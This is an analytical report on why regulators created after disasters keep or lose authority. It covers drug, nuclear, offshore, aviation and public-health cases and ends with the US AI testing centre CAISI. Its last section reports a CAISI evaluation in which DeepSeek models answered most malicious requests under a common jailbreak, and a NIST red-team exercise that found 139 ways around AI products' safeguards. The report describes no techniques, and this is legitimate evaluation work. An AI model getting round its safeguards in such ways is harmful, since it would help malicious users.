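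The boards also began differently. The NTSB took over an existing staff, and its investigations of air accidents have legal priority over those of other agencies. The CSB started from nothing after EPA and OSHA had spent years doing the work, so critics could call it superfluous from the start. The CSB has also caused some of its own problems. Its chairman resigned in 2015 after members of Congress from both parties complained about his management and slow investigations.

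All of these differences favour the NTSB, so two cases aren't enough to tell which mattered most. The OFR helps a little as a third case, because it has no accidents to investigate and had stronger financial protection than either board, but three cases can still only suggest explanations.

### The Office of Financial Research

During the 2008 crisis, American officials didn't know how much the big financial firms owed one another, so Congress created the Office of Financial Research (OFR) in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 to collect the missing data and look for threats to the financial system. The office is part of the Treasury Department and mainly serves the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of financial regulators.

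The Office of Financial Research received unusually strong powers and protections for a research body. It can subpoena data from financial companies, though it has to coordinate with the company's regulator first. Its director serves a six-year term, must report to Congress every year, and doesn't have to clear that testimony with anyone. A levy on large financial companies funds the office, so Congress doesn't vote on its budget each year. But the Dodd-Frank Act does not say that the president needs a reason to dismiss the director.

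The data in the table below come from the Office of Financial Research's *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Report and Plan* for fiscal 2019 and fiscal 2021, and its *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report* for fiscal 2027. Staff numbers are full-time equivalents averaged over the year, so they lag behind a sudden cut.

| Fiscal year | Spending ($ million) | Staff | Kind of figure |
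|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 65.3 | 127 | Actual |
| 2014 | 81.3 | 166 | Actual |
| 2015 | 84.7 | 194 | Actual |
| 2016 | 94.9 | 208 | Actual |
| 2017 | 89.2 | 219 | Actual |
| 2018 | 83.0 | 190 | Estimate made during the year |
| 2019 | 59.9 | 105 | Actual |
| 2020 | 75.3 | 128 | Estimate made during the year |
| 2021 | 70.5 | 111 | Actual |
| 2022 | 76.7 | 119 | Actual |
| 2023 | 98.9 | 134 | Actual |
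| 2024 | 119.1 | 162 | Actual |
| 2025 | 100.5 | 189 | Actual |
| 2026 | 85.5 | 72 | Estimate |
| 2027 | 62.0 | 72 | Estimate |

Five years after its founding, the OFR was still growing. Its first director, Richard Berner, left at the end of 2017, a year before his term ended, and the office had no permanent director until June 2019. In August 2018, officials told around 40 employees they would be laid off (Schroeder 2018). The administration planned to keep about 140 people, but more left than it expected, and by 2019 the staff had fallen by 52 percent in two years. The next director, Dino Falaschetti, had worked for a congressman who wanted to close the OFR, but he promised Congress that he would ask for the resources the office needed, according to Morning Consult's *Office of Financial Research Picks Up Hiring After Trump Cuts, Director Says*. Ten years after its founding, the OFR was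 still about half its former size.

Under President Biden it grew again, to 205 people by January 2025, according to GARP (2026), an association of risk managers. Then the cuts resumed. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to remove its funding through a budget bill, but the Senate's parliamentarian ruled that the provision didn't belong there. The administration cut the office's staff instead. Government Executive's *A federal office designed to stave off the next financial crisis* (2026) reported that buyouts and departures had reduced the staff to about 100, and that in March 2026 managers announced layoffs to bring it down to 70. The cut looks smaller in the 2026 spending estimate because about $23.5 million of that estimate is the one-off cost of reducing the staff.

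The levy gave the OFR little protection, because the Treasury decided how much of it the office could spend. It may even have done some harm, because the administration could shrink the office without a vote. The CSB depends on Congress for its money every year, so each attempt to close it has led to a public vote, and it has won them all. An annual vote might have gone badly for the OFR, since many Republicans wanted it gone, but they would have had to defend the decision. The OFR has lasted, as Lewis's results on budget review would suggest, but with about a third of its former staff.

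The party in the White House explains the changes in staffing better than attention to finance does. The first big cut came a decade after the crisis, when markets were calm, which fits the erosion prediction. But the market panic of March 2020 did not bring the staff back. In 2021 the office had 111 people, fewer than the 145 it had planned for before the panic. Twice, staff numbers rose most under a Democratic president and fell under a Republican one. The cuts save money for the large banks that pay the levy, but they do not reduce the government's deficit.

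The office has become less public as well as smaller. In 2018 it described its mission as serving the council "and public". The mission described in its 2027 budget is principally to support the council and its member agencies, and no longer mentions the public. The office used to report how many research papers it published each year (34 in 2016 and 20 in 2017), but later stopped using this as a measure of performance. It now measures how promptly it answers the council and updates its online monitors. It exceeded its targets on those measures in 2025, when it lost 47 percent of its workforce. Current and former employees told Government Executive that the administration had tried to limit what the office published.

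The office still has some authority. It recently began collecting data on a part of the market for short-term secured loans that regulators had never been able to see, adding more than $5 trillion of lending to the $7 trillion already visible. In its latest annual report, the office still warned about hedge funds' growing dependence on such loans. The New Republic's *Trump Is Silencing Government Warning Signals of an Economic Crash* noted that warning, though the opinion piece otherwise describes an office under attack.

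The most likely explanation for the OFR's weakness is that hardly anyone can see its benefit, as Patashnik argued of public health rules. Accident investigators arrive after the public has seen the wreckage, while the OFR warns about things that haven't happened. More than 50 former officials and academics signed a letter defending the OFR in 2025, but few voters have heard of the office. AI testers are more like the OFR than either board in this respect, because they mostly look for dangers before release. They could become more like the boards by also investigating AI incidents that have harmed someone and publishing the causes.

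### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 because members wanted their own advice on complicated technologies, so that they wouldn't have to rely on the president's experts. No disaster prompted it. The office's governing board had equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans from both chambers. The office produced about 750 reports, and by 1995 it had about 140 permanent staff and cost around $22 million a year.

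The Republicans who won both chambers in 1994 had promised to cut Congress's own spending, and the office was easy to cut. It could not cite accidents to justify its work, most of its readers worked in Congress, and some Republicans remembered its sceptical reports on President Reagan's missile defence plans. Congress closed it even though its board was split evenly between the parties, contrary to the usual pattern in Lewis's data.

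Bodies created without a crisis are not always weaker than those created after one. The Office of Technology Assessment kept its role for 23 years, while the Office of Financial Research, created after the worst financial crisis in decades, lost half its staff within nine. Recurring accidents after a body opens seem to protect it more than the accident that led to its creation. Congress has since rebuilt some of the Office of Technology Assessment's capacity inside its auditor, the Government Accountability Office, where the technology specialists share a budget with audits that members of both parties regularly request.

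## How have regulators with binding powers fared?

If the erosion prediction is right, regulators that can keep a drug off the market or a reactor shut down should have lost more authority than the NTSB or the Office of Financial Research, because they cost industry more. Five cases allow a rough check: the American drug regulator, Japan's nuclear regulator, the American offshore drilling regulator, American state and local health officials, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

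### The Food and Drug Administration

In autumn 1937 more than 100 Americans died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid form of an early antibacterial drug. Its maker had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous solvent, without testing the mixture for safety, and no law required a test. The FDA could seize the remaining bottles only because the word "elixir" implied that they contained alcohol, which they didn't. Congress had been considering a stronger drug law since 1933, and in June 1938 it passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which required companies to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before they sold it. But if the agency didn't object within 60 days, the company could start selling the drug.

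In September 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer reviewing the application, thought the safety data were too thin and kept asking for more. Each request restarted the 60 days after which the drug would be approved automatically if the FDA did not object. Meanwhile, doctors in West Germany and Australia noticed that women who had taken thalidomide in pregnancy were having babies with severely shortened limbs. About 10,000 children worldwide had such defects, very few of them in the United States. The Washington Post told Kelsey's story in July 1962. Until then, Senator Estes Kefauver's bill on the drug industry, which had grown out of hearings on prices, had been losing its strongest provisions. In October Congress passed it without a dissenting vote. Companies now had to prove with controlled trials that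 a drug worked, and the FDA's failure to object no longer counted as approval.

The FDA gained its strongest powers because of the thalidomide disaster, though it had mostly kept the drug out of the United States. Few regulators get such clear evidence of their value, because the harm they prevent usually can't be seen in other countries either.

Companies and economists then complained that Americans got new medicines years after Europeans did, and in October 1988 AIDS activists protested at FDA headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs. Congress kept the standards of evidence and gave the FDA more money. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies pay fees when they apply for approval, and the agency commits to review deadlines. It negotiates these commitments with the industry every five years, and the current fees expire in September 2027.

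These fees now cover most of the cost of reviewing drugs, so the FDA depends on the companies it regulates, much as Culpepper's account of quiet politics would predict. Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs, although FDA staff disputed their data. But companies that pay for reviews also want enough reviewers. Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* that the agency had more than 1,000 open posts in November 2026, after a mass departure of staff the year before, and that the shortage was hurting drug companies.

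The FDA commissioner has little legal protection. The Act gives the agency's powers to the health secretary, who delegates them to the commissioner, and the president can dismiss the commissioner at any time. Secretaries had rarely overruled the agency openly before December 2011, when Kathleen Sebelius rejected its decision to let girls under 17 buy an emergency contraceptive without a prescription. A federal judge ruled in 2013 that her reasons were political and ordered the agency to allow the sales.

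In 2026 the pressure came from the president. FDA commissioner Marty Makary had resisted approving fruit-flavoured e-cigarettes, and Collins, Tinker and colleagues (2026) reported in *FDA chief to depart after Trump signed off on ousting him* that an angry President Trump pressed him about them directly. The FDA changed its position in early May, and Makary resigned on 12 May. This looks like the informative kind of case, in which a political leader did not welcome what the agency was doing. However, the account relies on unnamed officials and omits what the agency's scientists had concluded about the products. Makary had also angered drug companies and opponents of abortion, so e-cigarettes weren't the only reason he left.

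Companies also complained that the FDA often overruled its own career scientists under Makary, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA Commissioner Marty Makary to resign, capping turbulent tenure*. His deputy, a lawyer, replaced him temporarily and was the first person in more than half a century to run the agency without a degree in medicine or science, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FDA chief’s resignation widens a leadership gap at the nation’s health department* (2026). In November the White House withdrew its nominee for the permanent post, who had lost support in the Senate over vaccines, abortion drugs and flavoured e-cigarettes, according to Gardner's *White House pulls nomination for FDA nominee Overton* (2026).

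The FDA still has the powers Congress gave it in 1938 and 1962. In practice, it has lost some authority over products that matter to a president or his supporters. These include e-cigarettes, vaccines and abortion pills, which were all prominent issues, so fading attention can't explain the loss. The formal powers have most likely lasted because companies need them too. Doctors and patients trust a new medicine partly because the FDA has checked it, so abolishing the check would make a company's own approvals less valuable.

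### Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns in three reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The regulator at the time belonged to the industry ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. A commission that Japan's parliament set up concluded in 2012 that the power companies had captured their regulator. That September, the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) replaced the old regulator under a new statute.

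Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) is attached to the environment ministry and has five commissioners. The prime minister appoints them for five years with parliament's consent and can't dismiss them for an unwelcome decision. Every reactor had to pass a review under new standards before restarting. The law also limited reactors to 40 years of operation, with one extension of up to 20 years if the NRA agreed.

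The NRA used these powers even when doing so was expensive for the industry. Its standards required each plant to build a backup facility, away from the reactor, that could cool the reactor after a terrorist attack. In 2019 power companies asked for more time to build these facilities, and the NRA refused. A reactor at the Sendai plant had to shut down in March 2020 because its owner had missed the deadline. A year later the NRA banned the Tokyo Electric Power Company, which owned the Fukushima plant, from running its largest remaining plant because of security failures there. The ban lasted until December 2023.

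By then the government wanted more nuclear power. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had pushed up the price of imported gas, and in February 2023 an Asahi Shimbun poll found, for the first time since the accident, that a majority supported restarting reactors. In May parliament moved the limit on reactor lifetimes out of the nuclear safety law and into the electricity law, which the industry ministry administers. The ministry can now exclude from the limit years in which a reactor stood idle for a safety review, so some reactors may run more than 60 years after they first started.

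The NRA did not try to keep the power it was losing. It had said in 2020 that how long reactors may operate was a question of energy policy, not one for a safety regulator. Officials from its secretariat discussed the change privately with the ministry in 2022, before the commissioners took it up in public. The commissioners approved their part of the plan by four votes to one in February 2023. Akira Ishiwatari, a geologist, voted against it because he saw no new scientific finding that justified the change and didn't think it would make reactors safer.

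Under the 2023 law, Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) must inspect reactors for ageing after 30 years and at least once every ten years after that, and it can still refuse to let one continue. Whether the law weakened safety depends on how strict these inspections are. Without a fixed limit on operating life, the NRA has to find a specific fault in an old reactor to stop it, and defend that finding against a company and a ministry that both want the reactor to run.

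In November 2024, Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority rejected a reactor restart application for the first time. It could not rule out an active fault under the second reactor at Tsuruga, and the standards don't allow important buildings above one. The owner had spent years collecting evidence against an active fault and said it would apply again. The government was trying to restart more reactors but didn't overrule the decision.

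In January 2026, the NRA again refused a plant, announcing that it would scrap its review of Hamaoka because the owner, Chubu Electric Power, had deliberately manipulated data about the strongest earthquake the plant might face, according to The Japan News' *Japan’s Hamaoka Nuclear Plant May See New Screenings amid Data Fraud Scandal* (2026). Even a regulator with all the legal powers it needs can depend on the company for its facts, and the NRA had learned of the manipulation from a whistleblower.

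The NRA later relaxed the deadline for anti-terrorism facilities that it had enforced at Sendai. By February 2026, companies had missed it at 11 of the 12 reactors concerned, according to The Japan News' *NRA Looks to Review Deadline for N-Plants to Install Anti-Terrorism Facilities* (2026). The NRA's chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, argued that a regulator shouldn't enforce rules that nobody can follow, and denied that the review was deregulation. In August the NRA decided to count the five-year deadline from the start of commercial operation instead of from its approval of the plant's construction plans. This saved a reactor at Onagawa from a possible shutdown in December and gave one at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa about 19 more months, according to Aliyeva's *Japan extends deadline for nuclear anti-terror facilities*. Critics say that companies should finish the facilities before running the reactors.

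Yamanaka may be right that the original deadline was unrealistic, but the companies made the same case in 2019 and the NRA turned them down. Between that refusal and the extension, the government became far more enthusiastic about nuclear power. In July 2026 it set its first numerical targets for replacing old reactors, with up to five by the 2040s and as many as 14 by the 2050s, according to a Japan Times article reposted by nuclear-news (*Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain*, 2026). *Japan Unveils New Energy Policy Package* (Ohno, 2026) reports that in August a council chaired by Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi called for maximum use of nuclear power. Nobody has shown that ministers asked for the extension, but the commissioners may have acted without being asked because they knew what ministers wanted.

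Costs to industry and a change in energy policy explain the NRA's loss of authority better than partisanship does. The party in power at the time had governed Japan since three months after the NRA opened. Fading fear of another accident probably made the policy change possible.

### American offshore drilling

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 people. Nearly 5 million barrels of oil escaped over the next three months. The Minerals Management Service, part of the Interior Department, was responsible for rig safety but also leased out the seabed and collected the revenue. AP's *Trump administration to rejoin offshore drilling agencies* (2026) describes a 2008 report in which the department's inspector general found that employees had accepted gifts from energy companies and used drugs with the companies' staff.

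In May 2010 the interior secretary, Ken Salazar, ordered the agency's breakup. From October 2011 the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management handled leases and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement enforced safety rules, while a third office collected the revenue. A presidential commission on the spill thought this wasn't enough and recommended that Congress create an independent safety agency within the department, with a director serving a fixed term. Congress never created one, so a later secretary could undo the separation with another order.

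The safety bureau took until April 2016 to issue its main rule on well control. The rule set stricter requirements for blowout preventers, the stacks of valves that should seal a well in an emergency and had failed on the Deepwater Horizon. In May 2019 the Trump administration loosened the rule, for example by letting companies use independent inspectors that the bureau had not approved and giving them more choice in how they monitored wells from shore. The bureau said it had left about 80 percent of the provisions unchanged, but that figure doesn't show how important the changed ones were. The Biden administration restored some of the stricter requirements in August 2023. It also gave the safety bureau responsibility for offshore wind, according to *Trump Administration Moves to Reunify Offshore Regulators Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster* (Schuler, 2026).

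The two halves have now merged again. The Interior Department announced the plan in April 2026, and on 10 July Secretary Doug Burgum signed an order combining them in a new Marine Minerals Administration (Stevenson, 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). Two days earlier, senior Democrats in Congress had asked for an investigation because they feared weaker oversight (Northey and Stevenson, 2026, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*). They couldn't stop the merger because Burgum's order, like Salazar's, didn't need a vote in Congress.

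The department promised "no regulatory rollbacks", according to Rigzone's *DOI Plans to Merge BSEE, BOEM*, and the industry's trade association argued that having two agencies administer one statute causes delays and inconsistent decisions. The complaint has some merit, since separation hadn't guaranteed good oversight. The Government Accountability Office found in 2016 that the safety bureau's reorganisation had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its investigations and enforcement. But the merger recreates the old conflict of interest, because the director responsible for meeting the leasing schedule will also be responsible for inspectors who can delay it. The pressure to drill is also growing. Schuler points out that Congress has ordered 30 lease sales in the Gulf and six in Alaska's Cook Inlet over the coming decades.

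As of July 2026, offshore regulators had lost no statutory powers, and it was too early to tell whether the merger had changed how they used them. Since 2010, every important change under Democrats has tightened the rules, and every important change under Republicans has loosened them. The Republican changes were also the ones the industry wanted, so we can't separate the effect of partisanship from that of industry cost. The fading memory of the spill can't explain why the rules became stricter again in 2023.

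### Public health officials after COVID-19

American health officials already had most of their powers in law when the COVID-19 pandemic began. States had given them authority to isolate the sick, quarantine people who might have caught a disease, and close places where it could spread. From March 2020, governors and health officers used these powers on a scale few living Americans had seen. They closed schools and businesses, limited gatherings and later required masks.

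State legislatures began to take the powers back within about a year. The Center for Public Health Law Research (2021, 2022) at Temple University counted states with new laws limiting the executive's power to issue emergency health orders. It found 11 in June 2021, 19 by early November and 21 by the following May. KFF Health News' *Over Half of States Have Rolled Back Public Health Powers in Pandemic* gave a higher figure in September 2021 because its broader definition included bans on requiring vaccination. A later Washington Post analysis, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Restrictions on state public health authorities* (2023), reported at least 30 states.

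| Date of the count | States | What the count included | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 11 | New limits on state emergency health orders | Center for Public Health Law Research |
| September 2021 | At least 26 | Laws that permanently weakened public health powers | KFF Health News |
| 5 November 2021 | 19 | New limits on state emergency health orders | Center for Public Health Law Research |
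| 20 May 2022 | 21 | New limits on state emergency health orders | Center for Public Health Law Research |
| March 2023 | At least 30 | Laws since 2020 that limited public health authority | Washington Post, quoted by Marginal Revolution |

The Center for Public Health Law Research's *Trends in US State Public Health Emergency Laws, 2021–2022* (2023) found 191 new state laws on public health authority between January 2021 and May 2022. Of these, 65 reduced emergency powers, 17 expanded them, and many others regulated particular measures.

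Legislators acted while the public was still paying attention. Much of the legislation took effect when COVID-19 hospital admissions in some areas were near their pandemic peak. This is consistent with the shelter prediction for periods of high attention, although the officials' opponents included large parts of the public as well as politicians.

Partisanship was a strong influence. Nearly all the states in the Washington Post's count had Republican legislatures. In Kansas, a conservative legislature took powers from a Democratic governor and from local health officers. *Reasons for Turnover of Kansas Public Health Officials during the COVID-19 Pandemic*, an interview study, quotes a former official who thought that the legislature wanted to punish the governor and that public health "got caught in the middle". Republican legislatures also restrained Republican governors, so party rivalry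 isn't the whole explanation. North Dakota's legislature overrode Governor Doug Burgum's veto to ban state mask mandates.

Supporters of the laws made a serious argument about delegation. Jonathon Hauenschild of the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group whose model bill seems to have inspired dozens of state bills, told KFF Health News that governors had given a lot of authority to officials they had often appointed themselves. Emergency powers exist because legislatures can't react to an outbreak within days. A legislature that has had a year to debate school closures has a better claim to decide on them, because they affect education and livelihoods as well as infection. This argument is weaker for laws that also restrict quarantine for measles or other diseases.

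The power to overrule experts can weaken them even before anyone uses it. Indiana gave county commissioners the power to review health orders. In rural Ripley County, people immediately stopped reporting COVID-19 violations to the public health officer, David Welsh, because they knew the commissioners could reverse whatever he did.

Limits on authority can also outlast the anger that produced them. In 1989, during the AIDS epidemic, Oregon barred employers from requiring health workers to have an HIV vaccine if one became available. The law was still in force in 2021 and prevented the state from requiring health workers to have a COVID-19 vaccine. KCUR's *Weakened public health powers in Kansas raise outbreak risks* (2026) found that many of the limits on public health powers from the COVID-19 pandemic remained in June 2026, when Americans were worried about hantavirus and Ebola. At least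 15 laws in 11 states had made it harder to declare a public health emergency.

Patashnik considers reforms most vulnerable when only a few people bear the costs. In this case, nearly everyone bore the costs of the health officers' restrictions, which parents, churches and small businesses felt every day. Hardly any organised group had a financial reason to defend the officers, because no industry needed their approval to sell anything.

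### Aviation after the Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA has far too few engineers to check every aircraft design and every new aircraft itself, so it authorises company employees to do much of this work. It has roughly 400 certification engineers, while Boeing has at least 40,000 engineers, according to *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power*, a post on the travel blog View from the Wing. Members of a special unit inside Boeing represent the FAA, but Boeing employs and pays them. Some proposals for private auditors of AI companies would create a similar dependence.

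In October 2018 a new law encouraged the FAA to delegate even more. Later that month a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, and in March 2019 another crashed in Ethiopia. The two crashes killed 346 people. In both, flight-control software relied on a faulty reading from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing employees had done much of the software's safety assessment for the FAA.

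In November 2019 the FAA took back the final check on each new 737 MAX, and in February 2022 it did the same for the 787 because of production defects. After this check, the FAA or its representative issues an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that a finished aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly. The check wouldn't have prevented the two crashes, because the dangerous software was part of the approved design. Congress addressed design in a December 2020 law, which barred the FAA from delegating approval of certain critical new features until it had checked Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would react. The law also introduced fines for managers who pressured members of the special unit.

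Two years later Congress relaxed one of the law's requirements. Aircraft designs approved after December 2022 had to have a modern system for alerting crews to faults, but two new versions of the MAX lacked the system and had not been approved by then. Congress lifted the deadline for them and required Boeing to make other safety improvements instead. Boeing had said it might cancel one of the versions if it had to redesign the cockpit. This is the clearest example of erosion in the aviation case, and it came when a single company faced a large cost and the public was paying much less attention than in 2019.

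In August 2023 FAA officials also tried to give the final checks back to Boeing. The transportation department's inspector general later found that they had no objective criteria for doing so and had relied on only three inspections for the 787 decision, according to View from the Wing. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX during an Alaska Airlines flight. The FAA kept the final checks and limited Boeing's production of the model. A new shock had strengthened the regulator again, as Coffee's theory of the regulatory sine curve would predict.

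On 29 September 2025 the FAA let Boeing issue some certificates again, with the company's representatives and FAA inspectors alternating weeks. From 20 July 2026 Boeing could issue all of them, a change that *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* (Walsh, 2026) describes as the result of an eight-month safety review. The FAA (2026) said it had seen "comparable production quality findings" in Boeing's weeks and its own. Alternating weeks was a sensible test because both groups saw aircraft from the same factories. But the FAA's statement contains no figures, and Boeing's representatives knew throughout the trial that the agency was comparing them with its own inspectors.

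The FAA still has formal authority over Boeing. It can take the final checks away from Boeing again, and it says it will continue its inspections and audits and free its inspectors to look for problems earlier in production. Boeing's general authorisation runs for three years from May 2025. The FAA most likely returned the final checks to Boeing because the agency has few inspectors, Boeing's production had improved by the agency's account, and slow certification costs the company money. Democrats and Republicans both supported stronger oversight after the crashes, so partisanship explains little of the decision.

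### What the regulators lost, and why

| Regulator | Main protection | What it lost | Years after the shock | Likeliest reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | Statute, reputation and the value of its approvals | Actual authority over some politically sensitive products | 49 and 64 after the 1962 amendments | Pressure from political leaders |
| Japan's NRA | Statute and fixed terms | The limit on reactor lifetimes, but not its power to refuse a restart | 12 | Energy policy and industry cost |
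| Offshore regulators | Their statutory powers; only a secretary's order kept them apart | Parts of the 2016 rule, then their separation | 9 and 16 | Party change and industry cost |
| Health officials | State statutes | Formal emergency powers | 1 to 3 | Partisan and public backlash |
| FAA | Its right to withdraw delegated work | Nothing formal; it returned final checks to Boeing | 6 and 7 | Limited staff and industry cost |

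Partisan conflict and presidential intervention explain the fastest and most direct losses of authority in these cases. Cost to industry explains more of the slow losses, in which officials move a deadline or return a task years after the accident. Lapsed attention rarely triggers such changes and seems to matter mainly because it makes them easier for politicians to make. In Japan the trigger was an energy crisis, and at the FAA it was a backlog of work that the agency wanted to hand back.

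The comparison with advisory bodies doesn't suggest that binding powers are especially fragile. The Office of Financial Research lost most of its staff even though it couldn't forbid anything, while the FDA and the NRA can still refuse to approve a drug or a reactor. Approval powers may last because companies come to need the approval. An airline won't accept a jet without a certificate, and a drug company can use FDA approval to persuade doctors. Public health orders and offshore inspections have no comparable value to the people who must comply with them. This is only a hypothesis based on five cases, and it fits the NRA less well because a power company sells the same electricity whoever approves its reactor.

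### The problem with famous cases

All five cases are well known partly because of how they turned out. Writers return to the FDA because it became unusually powerful and to offshore drilling because the old regulator failed so badly. Suppose 100 regulators gain powers after a disaster, and 20 triumph or collapse while the other 80 change slowly. If writers cover three-quarters of the dramatic cases and one in twenty of the others, readers will find 15 dramatic cases and only 4 ordinary ones. They could easily conclude that authority after a crisis either lasts for generations or disappears.

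Choosing a different case can reverse the conclusion. In July 1988 an explosion on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the British North Sea, killed 167 people. The energy department was responsible for both oil production and safety, as the Minerals Management Service later was in the United States. In 1991 the British government moved responsibility for safety to the Health and Safety Executive, a separate regulator, where it has stayed for 35 years. Anyone who studied only Piper Alpha would think that safety regulation, once separated from production, stays separate.

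The American cases aren't independent of one another, either. The FDA, the offshore regulators and the FAA all answered to the same president in 2026, so the changes at all three that year partly reflect one administration's priorities. The public health evidence has less of this problem because the Temple researchers looked at every state and counted laws that expanded powers as well as laws that reduced them. Researchers could do the same for regulators by using statutes and orders to list every one that gained powers after a disaster, then checking which powers each still had after five, ten and twenty years. Lewis's list of American agencies would be a good place to start.

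## What happened to the AI testing centre in the United States?

CAISI has had mixed fortunes, like the ordinary cases that writers tend to skip. Between January 2025 and December 2026 it kept its budget and went on testing models, but it lost three directors, its freedom to publish and some of its independence from the White House. Most of these losses happened while AI was heavily in the news, so the centre is a good test of the idea that experts lose authority because the public stops paying attention.

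### A change of party and of mission

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked the executive order on AI that Joe Biden had signed in October 2023. The revocation didn't close the US AI Safety Institute, which came from that policy, because the Commerce Department had set it up separately. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, complaining that officials had long used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation.

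The centre still tested whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, but its new mission focused more on industry and foreign competition. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, an autumn 2025 press release, describes the centre as the main point of contact in the government for companies. Trump's AI Action Plan had also directed the centre to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models.

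The release announced one of these evaluations, in which CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks (standardised tests). The best American model solved over 20 percent more of the software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Lutnick said the report made clear that "American AI dominates".

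The findings may well be right, but the administration also wanted to hear them, so their publication says little about CAISI's authority.

NIST had already withheld a less convenient study, mostly of American systems. In October 2024, about 40 researchers in a different NIST programme spent two days attacking several AI products and found 139 new ways around their safeguards. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* cites people who told WIRED that the report was withheld to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. If they are right, officials suppressed the findings because they guessed what the next president would want. A former NIST employee said that releasing such studies had been very difficult under Biden too, so the centre may never have been as free to publish as it seemed.

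### Money and staff

Congress set aside up to $10 million for the institute in March 2024. More than two years later, the centre's allocation was still $10 million a year, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Transformer also counts a $10 million loan from the government's Technology Modernization Fund, spread over two years, which brought the total for 2026 to about $15 million. The loan probably explains why Transformer puts the centre's budget at about a sixth of its British counterpart's, while Associated Press puts it at an eighth.

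Meanwhile, the workload has grown. In August 2024 the institute signed testing agreements with two developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, and by May 2026 CAISI had agreements with five. Even with the loan, its funding per developer fell from $5 million to $3 million, before adjusting for inflation. This measure is crude, because the centre also does research and tests foreign models, but it fits the pattern of a budget holding steady while the work grows.

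CAISI has a good reputation among specialists, and Transformer reports that it is widely believed to have some of the best technical staff in Washington. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead work at OpenAI on making models behave as their developers intend. Associated Press mentions staff departures but gives no numbers.

### Three leaders in four months

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director of CAISI, and the White House forced him out four days later. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials had only then realised he had worked for Anthropic. The administration was already feuding with the company, and Hindustan Times reported that some officials thought the feud explained the decision.

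Chris Fall, a neuroscientist who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, took over about a week later and resigned in July. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, gives no reason for his departure, but a Commerce official indicated that everyone had understood the appointment to be temporary. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head and was still doing both jobs in November.

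Fall may therefore have left for innocent reasons. But if he was only a stopgap, CAISI has had no permanent director since the White House removed Burns. An acting head who also runs a much larger agency has less time to argue for the centre in meetings.

### Executive Order 14409

In May the centre, CAISI, announced that it would test models from Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. The announcement soon disappeared from the Commerce Department's website. White House officials had told CAISI to take it down while they finished an executive order on AI security, according to Hindustan Times.

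According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, Trump was due to sign a stronger version of the order on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns. On 2 June he signed a reduced version, Executive Order 14409.

The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to design a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. A model that scores above a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks the developer for up to 30 days of access before the developer releases the model to a first group of trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.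 The developer can refuse. The order states that it gives the government no power to require a licence or advance permission for a model, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*.

The NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no expert outside the agency can catch its mistakes. The threshold is also secret, so a developer whose model falls just below it can't show the public how close the model came.

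About a week after Trump signed the order, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies implemented the order. Some of their colleagues were annoyed because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Hindustan Times reported that a national-security memo from the same week named the security officials who would deal with AI threats and left out CAISI.

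*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House finished the voluntary testing framework by its deadline at the start of August. As of 10 September, it still hadn't released the text, according to CBS News (2026). CAISI wasn't publishing in November either. Officials had presented the June instruction as applying during implementation, so it arguably should have ended when the framework was ready. They could reply that agencies were still implementing the order, but outsiders can't check how much work was left because the framework is secret.

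### Who decided on Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6

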